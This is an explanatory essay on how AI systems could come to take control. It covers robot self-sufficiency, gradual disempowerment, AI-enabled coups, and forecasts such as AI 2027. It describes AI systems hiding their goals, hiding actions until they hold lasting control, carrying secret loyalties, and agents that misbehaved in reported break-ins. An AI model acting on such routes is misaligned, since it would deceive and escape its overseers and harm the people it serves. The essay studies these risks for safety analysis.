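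A company can profit from robots that cannot maintain themselves, as long as the robots earn more than it costs to have people do all the repairs. Good sales figures for humanoids would therefore not show that the robots could maintain themselves.

### From theme parks to a hundred million robots

Cotra asked Lee whether people could extrapolate from the growth in robot production, as they do for solar panels, once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough. Lee agreed that manufacturing becomes fairly predictable once it has taken off. But he expected it to take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that were cheap to run and easy to repair.

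Production of humanoid robots is growing fast. Chinese companies shipped 14,400 in 2025, about eight in ten worldwide, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, which implies a world total of roughly 18,000. Counts for the first half of 2026 vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from one research firm and more than 22,000 from another, Counterpoint, which put the increase over a year earlier at close to 300%. A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reported that Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September.

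Starting from about 50,000 robots in 2026, the number that might be working in 2036 depends on how fast production grows and how long each robot lasts before it is beyond repair.

| How long a robot lasts | Production doubles every year | Production doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 102 million | 5.3 million |
| One year | 51 million | 1.6 million |
| One month | 4.3 million | 130,000 |
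| One week | 1 million | 31,000 |

With yearly doubling and durable robots, the total passes Lee's lower figure of 100 million in the year Cotra's ten years run out. So the industry could meet her forecast at its recent pace, but it would have to sustain that pace for a decade, which would be hard for any industry, and build robots that last far longer than a few weeks.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. The 2026 figures are weaker evidence against him than they might seem, because most of the third-quarter growth came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, where customers will pay for a robot that looks like a person. Chimelong, a Chinese theme-park company, expected to have about 1,000 robots from the manufacturer AgiBot by the end of the year. Another company's robots had moved from trials to more demanding daily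 work in pharmacies. In factories and warehouses, humanoids were mostly still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to Counterpoint's Ethan Qi, who expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

These uses fit Lee's prediction that factories will prefer specialised robots. He said a robot bolted to the floor can already do 90% of many jobs, and a person can bring it the box of parts. He expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of a job and a person to do the rest. That could be highly profitable and still leave AI systems dependent on people in thousands of places.

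Tesla hopes to change this. It has begun making production-quality robots in California, and Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That would be about a million a year, roughly twenty times the likely world total for 2026. Musk has missed schedules before, which is a good reason to expect fewer. Engineers still have to sort out about 10,000 parts and production details, and the robots need rare-earth magnets whose supply from China is restricted, according to a Russian report, *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

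### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even with enough good robots, AI systems would still need knowledge of how to do the work. Lee asked his listeners to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving their machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because much of the workers' knowledge is tacit, learned through practice and never written down. For example, thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

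Cotra answered that companies may train AI systems on this knowledge before any disaster, because automating the work would be profitable. She added that AI systems may also become good enough at learning to study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through experiment. Her ten-year forecast assumes progress on both.

Lee wasn't sure that automating the work of people in chip fabs would pay so well, since most routine tasks there are probably automated already and the remaining workers may not be what slows production. Collier pointed to the shortage of trained workers whenever the United States tries to build its own fabs, and Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. The profit motive for automation seems real, but it is strongest at the fabs. Collier doubted that it would extend to the thousands of suppliers of minor parts and materials,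 whose knowledge an AI system would also need. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps, much as language models learned essay writing, coding and history together after decades of separate programs for chess and arithmetic.

Learning by experiment, unlike reading, is limited by how long physical processes take. An advanced chip takes roughly three months and hundreds of steps to manufacture, so anyone who changes an early step may wait months to see the effect on the finished chip. A very intelligent system could run many trials at once, measure wafers partway through and learn more from each trial. It would still learn much more slowly than a program that practises chess, but if it inherited enough working chips to last for years, it might have time to learn this way.

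### Routes without humanoid robots

Cotra thinks humanoid robots may not be the only way for AI systems to stop depending on people. Superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in lab research that leads to tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines. These machines would avoid the problems with robot hands and elbow motors, because living cells already repair and copy themselves.

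Lee partly agrees about the technology. He compares a robot with human abilities to a mechanical bird. Aeroplanes beat birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. The human hand may likewise have advantages that steel and plastic can't match. Lee thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution, but that developing it might take decades.

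Cotra and Lee disagree here about how quickly a system far more intelligent than any person could invent radically new technology, and robot sales figures provide almost no evidence about that. Cotra says it is hard to justify a very low probability for this route. A high probability is equally hard to justify, because no such system exists and nobody knows how many slow experiments the research would need.

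### How few people would be enough

Full self-sufficiency is an extreme standard, and Cotra expects weaker milestones to be more useful to governments. One is how many people a given population of AI systems needs. Another is whether those people must be experts, or whether an AI could guide anyone through the work using a head-mounted camera and an earpiece.

Cotra guesses that AI systems now need tens of millions of people. She asked Lee whether a few thousand people might be enough in a future where robots did most physical work and people did the rest. Lee thought that number was far too low. He said that people climb telephone poles and move through crawl spaces to connect cables, and that a mine in Chile needs someone there. He agreed that an AI could in theory run a society by directing people through earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he hoped people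 wouldn't put up with it.

The number of people an AI needs matters because they could refuse to work. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one person in a thousand would willingly serve an AI trying to take over. That is about 8 million people worldwide, too few if the AI needs tens of millions and far more than enough if it needs a thousand. They would also have to be in the right places with the right skills, which is Lee's point about Chile. Cotra worries that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of defectors or coerced workers could keep the machines going against everyone else's wishes.

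In a later article for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggested measuring how much output an industry would lose if people stopped working in it. Farming would lose 100%, now as in the year 1000, because a combine harvester doesn't run a farm by itself. She names three thresholds:

- **Adequacy:** machines can produce something on their own, however slowly.
- **Parity:** removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people.
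- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output.

Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner only slows the computer down. For the industries that make and power AI, Cotra thinks that barely self-sufficient AI would come well before supremacy, and that at supremacy AI systems could easily take over the world. Adequacy might not be enough for self-sufficiency, because if machines could make chips without help but more slowly than old chips failed, the AI population would still shrink.

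Cotra expects AI to master AI research first. After that, she writes, adequacy in production would mainly require using AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Lee's objections about wear, repair and distant mines all suggest that building those machines would be most of the work.

### Borrowing the human economy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think an AI could become dangerous without an economy of its own. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the book's website, argues that an AI could use human computers, factories and laboratories until it developed something better. It could have existing robots build more efficient robot factories, and continue until it no longer needed people. Humans started out naked on the savannah with no industry, so Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence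 that started with human industry would not find this especially hard.

They also stress how fast AI systems multiply, and estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025. But extra copies of a model don't add physical labor, so the physical part of the AI systems' plan can still go only as fast as things can be built and repaired.

Their reply refutes the idea that dependence on people rules out a takeover, but it doesn't show that an AI could end that dependence quickly. Until then, the AI would have to keep tens of millions of people working. It would therefore have more reason to persuade, pay or threaten people than to kill them, and people would have time to resist if they understood what was happening.

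Robots that people have already bought could shorten this stage. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from becoming the bodies of hostile AI. They still expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. Among other measures, they recommend building in safety from the start, favouring specialised designs and banning some especially risky combinations of abilities. If Lee is right that specialised machines leave gaps for people to fill, favouring them would also keep AI systems dependent on people for longer. But specialised robots could be much less attractive to buyers, who value humanoids mostly because they can do many jobs.

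### RAND's four conditions

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, also led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They examined three kinds of global disaster, asking only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

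They found that extinction would be very hard to bring about but could not rule it out. They also concluded that the attempt would fail unless the AI met four conditions:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without people to support it.

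The last condition resembles Cotra's test but is easier to meet. Vermeer includes it because some people would survive the collapse of society, and the AI would have to take further action against them. The AI would therefore need to outlast the collapse, perhaps by years, but not to multiply indefinitely. Stored chips, some robots and a few working power plants might be enough.

Soares would reject the condition about objectives because, according to Scripps News, he thinks AI systems that didn't care about people could make the world unliveable just by building more and more computers. But machines would have to build and run those computers after people had gone, so his scenario depends on self-sufficient AI at least as much as Vermeer's does.

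Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* gives a different reply, arguing that people would lose control first and probably never regain it. The AI would need to hide its actions only until it was in control, and could then take as long as it liked to learn to manage without people. This is a fair criticism of any study that treats extinction as a single attack. It also means that most of the difficulty lies in the first step, when the AI has to gain lasting control while people can still cut off its power.

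### Does a threat need a plan?

Heidy Khlaaf and Eric Xing ask people who predict catastrophe to write down the steps and check them, and Vermeer and his colleagues did roughly that. CNN's article on the dispute compares such predictions with Musk's claim that SpaceX will put people on Mars in five to seven years. Anyone can check that claim by asking whether the company has a working vehicle or a lander, and it has neither.

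Soares thinks the details don't matter, because an AI that had learned to improve itself without help would find methods that people can't imagine and could build up advanced technology from almost nothing. Xing calls this sort of appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He doesn't mind it in casual conversation, but he thinks laws and regulations need a chain of physical evidence with measurable consequences.

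Soares is right that a prediction can be sound even if we don't know how the outcome will come about. An amateur who plays a strong chess program can be sure of losing, even though he can't predict which moves will beat him. If he could, he would play as well as the program. But his confidence comes from a long record of games played under known rules. We have no such record of software building an industry, so Soares has to support his prediction with argument.

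Adding detail to a scenario does not necessarily help. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project has contributed to two long scenarios, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, but according to Scripps News, even the more optimistic one ends with AI systems taking over at some vague point. A scenario with a hundred invented steps is also less likely to come true than one with ten, even if it is more vivid.

It seems more reasonable to ask what conditions a threat depends on, and what would show that they are getting closer. Cotra and Lee both offered such signs. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the production of humanoids and the share of chip-making and power-generation work done by machines. She would move her forecast for the robot route later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. Lee would move his earlier if humanoids became much cheaper and easier to repair. Evidence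 can count against both forecasts, as Khlaaf demands, but only for the robot route, since an AI that invented a wholly new technology might give no such warning.

Cotra would most like a detailed map of AI production that shows how many people each stage needs. Researchers could update it as those numbers fell, and they could start on it before settling whether any AI system would ever want to do without those people.

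## How control could pass to AI systems without a revolt

AI systems that depend on people have a reason not to destroy them. Governments also depend on people, which gives citizens much of their influence. A state that can't raise taxes or field an army without its citizens has a reason to keep them fairly content, whatever its leaders think of them. If AI systems replaced citizens as workers and soldiers, people could lose this influence even if no machine ever wanted power. They could lose it gradually, or a small group could use obedient machines to take it from them.

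### Why governments need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that control could pass to AI systems gradually. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they tend to fail if they treat people badly enough. That dependence is easy to overlook because no society has existed without it.

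Kulveit and colleagues argue that most governments depend largely on taxing what their citizens produce, which gives those governments a reason to pay for schools and protect people's rights. They note that about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, workers earn 60 of it, and the state taxes all income at 30%. The state collects 30, including 18 from workers. If half the workers stop work in protest, it loses at least 9, or 30% of its revenue.

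Now suppose AI makes the economy ten times larger but the workers' share falls to 5%. They earn 50, slightly less than before, while the state collects 300. If half of them stop working, the state loses only 7.5 in tax on their wages, or 2.5% of its revenue. The state could easily afford to make everyone rich, but people would then rely for their income on a state that hardly depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Their rulers need less from ordinary citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

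Governments also rely on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders and have relatives among the public. Automated forces would have no such ties, and AI surveillance could help a government break up a protest before it grew.

AI systems might advise ministers on which laws to pass, then write the laws and help judges interpret them. Ministers would still sign the laws and citizens would still vote. But the laws could become too complicated for anyone to follow without an AI system, and an official who wanted to check an AI decision might need another AI to explain it.

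Each of these steps could look like progress, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. A government that refused to take them might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay wealthy but no longer decide much, and a harsher one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

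The argument may underrate voting, which can lead a government to serve people whose labour it doesn't need. Politicians in many democracies court pensioners for their votes, even though pensioners pay little tax on wages and can't go on strike. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy. But neither case shows what would happen if a government needed almost nobody's labour. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its citizens for most other work.

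*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that Kulveit and colleagues, like others who describe a gradual loss of human influence, assume that AI progress continues without interruption as this happens. But mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by causing unrest or by leaving companies without enough customers to pay for new data centres. People would have their best chance of protecting their position then, while governments and companies still needed them.

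### Getting what can be measured

People might also lose the ability to see that something has gone wrong. The first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* explains how this could happen even before any AI system seeks influence.

Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that someone can measure quickly. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a system can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because nobody can quickly check whether her victory led to the society he wanted. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between these two kinds of task. Companies, police forces and governments would become extremely good at reaching their targets, but those targets would match what people cared about less and less.

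A police force, for example, might tell its AI systems to reduce complaints and make residents feel safer. At first they might do this by preventing crime. Later they might hide the force's failures and discourage people from complaining, because that is easier. People could correct the target at first, but as the system grew more complicated they would need AI to find the corrections, and that AI would also be optimizing for a measurable target. Christiano suggests there might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

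Organisations already chase bad targets, and outsiders sometimes notice. The US government surveys households about crimes whether or not anyone reported them to the police, so a police force can't make crime disappear from the statistics by discouraging reports. Independent checks are a good answer to Christiano's worry as long as someone outside the system runs them. They would be a much weaker answer if the same AI systems ran the survey and wrote the news about its results.

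### The case that people stay in charge

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers the best-known alternative to these scenarios. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will change society at the pace of earlier tools. They still think its effects could be large, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

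Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that run at different speeds. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations adopt the products. Adoption is often slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories began buying electric motors in the 1880s, for instance, but most of the productivity gain came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades too. Meanwhile, they expect controlling AI systems to become a growing part of most people's jobs.

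Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, so slow adoption alone doesn't answer them. The prediction about jobs is a better answer. If companies and governments need large numbers of people to control AI, those people will keep some of the bargaining power that workers have now. The two sides therefore disagree about whether human supervision will pay for itself. Like Hendrycks, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that supervise closely to lose to competitors that don't. That seems likely where mistakes cost little, but not where one mistake could bankrupt a company. Narayanan and Kapoor want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, so that companies would have to pay for more of the mistakes.

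*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is a fair point about the distant future, but Narayanan and Kapoor claim little about it. They describe a world with AI much more advanced than today's and say they don't know what comes after it. Their position is still not a mild version of the takeover argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, the scenario Thomas Larsen helped write.

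*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) revises some parts of that view in response to the break-ins of 2026. It acknowledges that the earlier view placed too much confidence in companies to take basic precautions, paid too little attention to what could go wrong while companies were still developing and testing a model, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. The paper now calls the control of AI agents an unsolved problem, but expresses cautious optimism that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest enough.

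They also think one of their main predictions has held up. The public learned of the agents' misbehaviour, and reacted fiercely, while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This is decent evidence that society can notice a break-in early, but it is less reassuring about a gradual loss of control, which has no victim like Hugging Face to raise the alarm. A ministry that slowly stopped questioning its AI system's advice might never produce an incident for anyone to report.

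### What the figures on reliance measure

Figures on how much people use AI are weak evidence about control, so they do little to settle who is right. For example, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

That is a huge change in who types the code, but people may still decide what the code should do. Compilers, which translate programmers' instructions into a form a processor can run, have written nearly all machine code for decades, and nobody thinks they control the software industry. Claude makes many more choices than a compiler does, so the comparison is limited. It would help to know how much of Claude's code a person read and understood before the company used it, and how well the engineers could work without Claude. *At a glance*, Narayanan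 and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes a June 2026 essay titled *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*.

A closer measure of control is Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. AI companies are also among the most eager users of AI, so their figures may be a poor guide to hospitals or tax offices.

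Adoption elsewhere has been slower. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, every firm would use AI in about 13 years, though adoption rarely rises at a constant rate. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of adoption. But the survey counts a bakery that uses a chatbot to write adverts the same as a bank that lets AI decide who gets a loan, even though the bank has given up far more control.

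Kulveit and colleagues propose more useful measures, such as the share of major business decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision. But they would not show whether people could resume making those decisions. A company that let AI choose its suppliers but kept staff who could do the job would be much safer than one that had dismissed them.

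### Handing over control on purpose

Some people in the AI industry are debating whether to give up control deliberately. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses planning to let AI systems take charge. He quotes an Axios report that top AI executives were pushing back against the view that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Axios's sources called this view common inside Anthropic, but Mowshowitz thinks that account largely repeats a line from OpenAI, a competitor, so it warrants caution.

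Jan Leike and Boaz Barak, two researchers Zvi discusses, reject handing over control. Barak wants people to stay in charge by using AI to monitor other AI and keeping well-aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Zvi replies that this would require a limit on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. Zvi thinks every way of avoiding a handover is at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligent AI.

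A handover that people freely agreed to could still disempower them, even though it wouldn't be an AI takeover, because they might later want control back and be unable to get it. A few executives or officials could also make the choice for everyone else, most of whom might never have agreed to it.

### A coup that needs few people

The faster route to losing control starts with an ambitious person. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a country, even an established democracy. Leaders of past coups needed many people to help them or at least stand aside. In December 2024, for example, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers held back from using force, and legislators got inside and voted the decree down within hours.

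Suppose a coup needs 20 unit commanders to obey, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so. The chance that they all obey is about 1%. If copies of one AI model command all 20 units and always make the same decision, the chance is 80%. It is close to 100% if someone has trained the model to obey the plotter.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help a person or small group seize power. A head of government or a general could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass every security test and later follow his orders instead of the government's. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion and planning until they were strong enough to take over.

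A person seeking power could carry out a coup using AI systems that simply follow orders, so the danger doesn't depend on machines having human motives. Someone convinced that AI will never want anything should still worry about such a coup, and may even have more reason to, since a machine with no aims of its own would have no reason to refuse.

The coup would not be an AI takeover while the plotter remained in charge, but he might soon lose control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter would have to trust his AI systems with power and couldn't easily use people to keep them in check. If the systems were misaligned, his coup would have removed the main obstacles to their taking over. The commenter adds that if the systems seized a country and then handed it to him as instructed, that would be some evidence that they were aligned with him.

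### Why obedience cuts both ways

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that work on alignment may increase the danger from people who want to use AI to seize power. They couldn't rely on a badly misaligned system to carry out a long plan, because it might pursue something else halfway through. As a system becomes more reliable at doing what its operators want, it becomes less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to an operator who wants to.

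They call this a trade-off rather than a dilemma because it depends on whose interests the system serves. A system that served only its owner could harm everyone else on the owner's behalf, while one that gave weight to everyone's interests would have no reason to help a plotter.

In practice, however, the training methods work for almost any goal. The same human ratings technique that makes a model considerate can also make it ruthless or remove its refusals. Anthropic researchers acknowledged in 2022 that one of their methods, in which an AI system supplies the feedback, would make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

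A system that refuses bad orders might seem to be the answer, but it could also refuse good ones.

| How the system behaves | Its developer tries to correct a fault | A leader orders it to help with a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | It accepts the correction | It helps |
| Resists any order it thinks is wrong | It may resist the correction | It resists, if its judgement is good |
| Accepts correction and shutdown, but won't help anyone seize power | It accepts the correction | It declines, unless the leader has it retrained first |

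The last system in the table looks the safest, but its safety depends largely on who can retrain it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test models for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. A plotter would then have to corrupt several systems instead of one. It would also help to require that people who answer to different institutions, such as a court and a parliament, agree before anyone retrains a military system.

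Some safety measures don't involve the trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that less racing between companies, outside assessments before release and clear liability would probably reduce both dangers. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is harder to judge. It prevents a few people from monopolising the model and helps independent safety researchers, but it also lets anyone remove the model's refusals of harmful requests.

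An AI system could make a coup harder without having power of its own. Many of the soldiers in Seoul did less than the president had ordered, without fighting him or taking charge themselves. A machine that stopped work in the same situation would provide much the same protection, and people could still switch it off.

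## How soon an uprising could happen

An uprising could happen only once all of its conditions were met. If AI systems could outthink people in 2028 but had no reason to turn on them until 2040, a revolt could not happen before 2040. A forecast of when AI will become highly capable therefore gives only one of the dates that matter. A coup by people using AI might come long before an uprising was possible, because they could use AI systems with no goals of their own.

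People often conflate the dates of different events when they discuss how soon AI could take over. In November 2026 Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wrote that he was very worried that within 3 to 12 months humanity might no longer control its future. When another user asked what people mean by such phrases, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that some mean extinction and others mean something like gradual disempowerment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the exchange and lists the dates separately, including when AI gains a given ability, when it changes the physical world, when people can no longer alter the course of events, when AI systems are visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead.

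### What each outcome has to wait for

| Outcome | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging incident | Agents with enough skill and access to do harm | A wish for power, robots |
| AI takeover | Systems that seek control and can stop people from taking it back | Many separate systems, robots that replace people |
| Uprising | The same in many systems at once, with force or the threat of it | Full self-sufficiency, as long as they can make people keep the machines running |
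| Deliberate extinction, by systems that mean to survive it | A goal that killing everyone would serve, the means to do it, and self-sufficient AI | Many separate systems |

Damaging incidents have already happened. The other three could be years apart, even in a very fast scenario. In *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In the worse of its two endings, they kill nearly everyone, but not until 2030, when robots can do the work that people did.

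### The questions behind the forecasts

The most alarming recent forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels, gives much later dates. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which put similar questions to 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023.

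| Who answered, and when | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | When would an AI company rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI? | Probably in 2027 |
| The same forecasters | Will AI that can automate all white-collar work arrive before 2028? | 35% to 65% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April and May 2026 | When will most of the panel agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation? | 80% before 2100; if so, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
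| AI researchers, late 2023 | When will machines, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% by 2047 |
| Some of the same researchers | Will AI cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power? | Median of 5% |

Only the last question concerns harm, and it combines extinction with disempowerment, so the 5% can't be divided between them. No question in the table covers whether AI systems would act together or could manage without people. The institute's panel left out physical work. Together, its two figures for experts imply a chance of about 40% by 2050. The panel answered before the Hugging Face attack, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

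Wording also makes a large difference. AI Impacts asked other researchers a narrower question, whether people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the change of wording seems to have doubled the estimate. It would be unwise to read much into the difference between 5% and 10% in any survey like this.

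Individual estimates of extinction are even harder to compare. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers the next decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance that the present course ends in a disaster such as human extinction at about 70%, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. The report mentions no deadline, so someone could agree with Kokotajlo's figure and expect the disaster in 2060.

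### Why the date moved to 2027

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of work inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%.

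Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) based the August forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that uplift would be 20 at the point when a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. On these guesses, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts that point in May 2028.

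If uplift doubled every three and a half months instead, the date would be November 2027. If uplift in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, it would be spring 2030. These dates are two and a half years apart, though both rest on assumptions within the range he takes seriously. Much of the evidence comes from asking programmers how much faster they feel. In September 2025, Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez about a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed they had worked faster. Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026 that its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

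The November update adds several simpler methods. One extends the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated and gives late 2027. A third extends Anthropic employees' reports of their own speed and gives mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is somewhat reassuring, but much of their data comes from one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

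Outsiders can't check much of that data either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. OpenAI later published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

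A more basic objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's benchmark trend implies. Real work is messier than a test that a program can mark. These records are strong evidence against using benchmark charts to estimate how long a real task AI can complete, but weaker evidence about the pace of progress at Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data.

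The forecasters have also changed direction before, moving their dates later during 2025. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo changed his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland changed his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months, and he could change it back as quickly if other companies' data look more like OpenAI's. Mowshowitz, who worries about the same dangers, thinks the chance of such a researcher in 2027 is somewhat below half and suspects that some people are overreacting.

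All these dates also apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. A long pause would make them wrong even if the forecasters had judged the technology correctly.

### Marking *AI 2027* against events

A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Lifland acknowledges this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that vague claims are more likely to be true but specific ones are still useful to work through. Specific claims also let people check predictions against what happens.

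In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario's own team judged that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. The best score on a test of fixing real software bugs was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team's estimate was about a year later once it allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff.

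The 65% is an average by category, which the team used because seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power. A simple average over the predictions gives 75%. The lowest score was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, someone from the *AI 2027* side said this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting level, not because growth had been so slow.

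By August the AI Futures Project put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It called the scenario's section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", partly because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. In November it calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The project graded its own scenario each time, though it published its figures and reasoning.

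None of these marks tests the scenario's frightening predictions, that AI systems will hide their goals from their makers and kill people in 2030. A correct prediction of OpenAI's revenue is not evidence for either.

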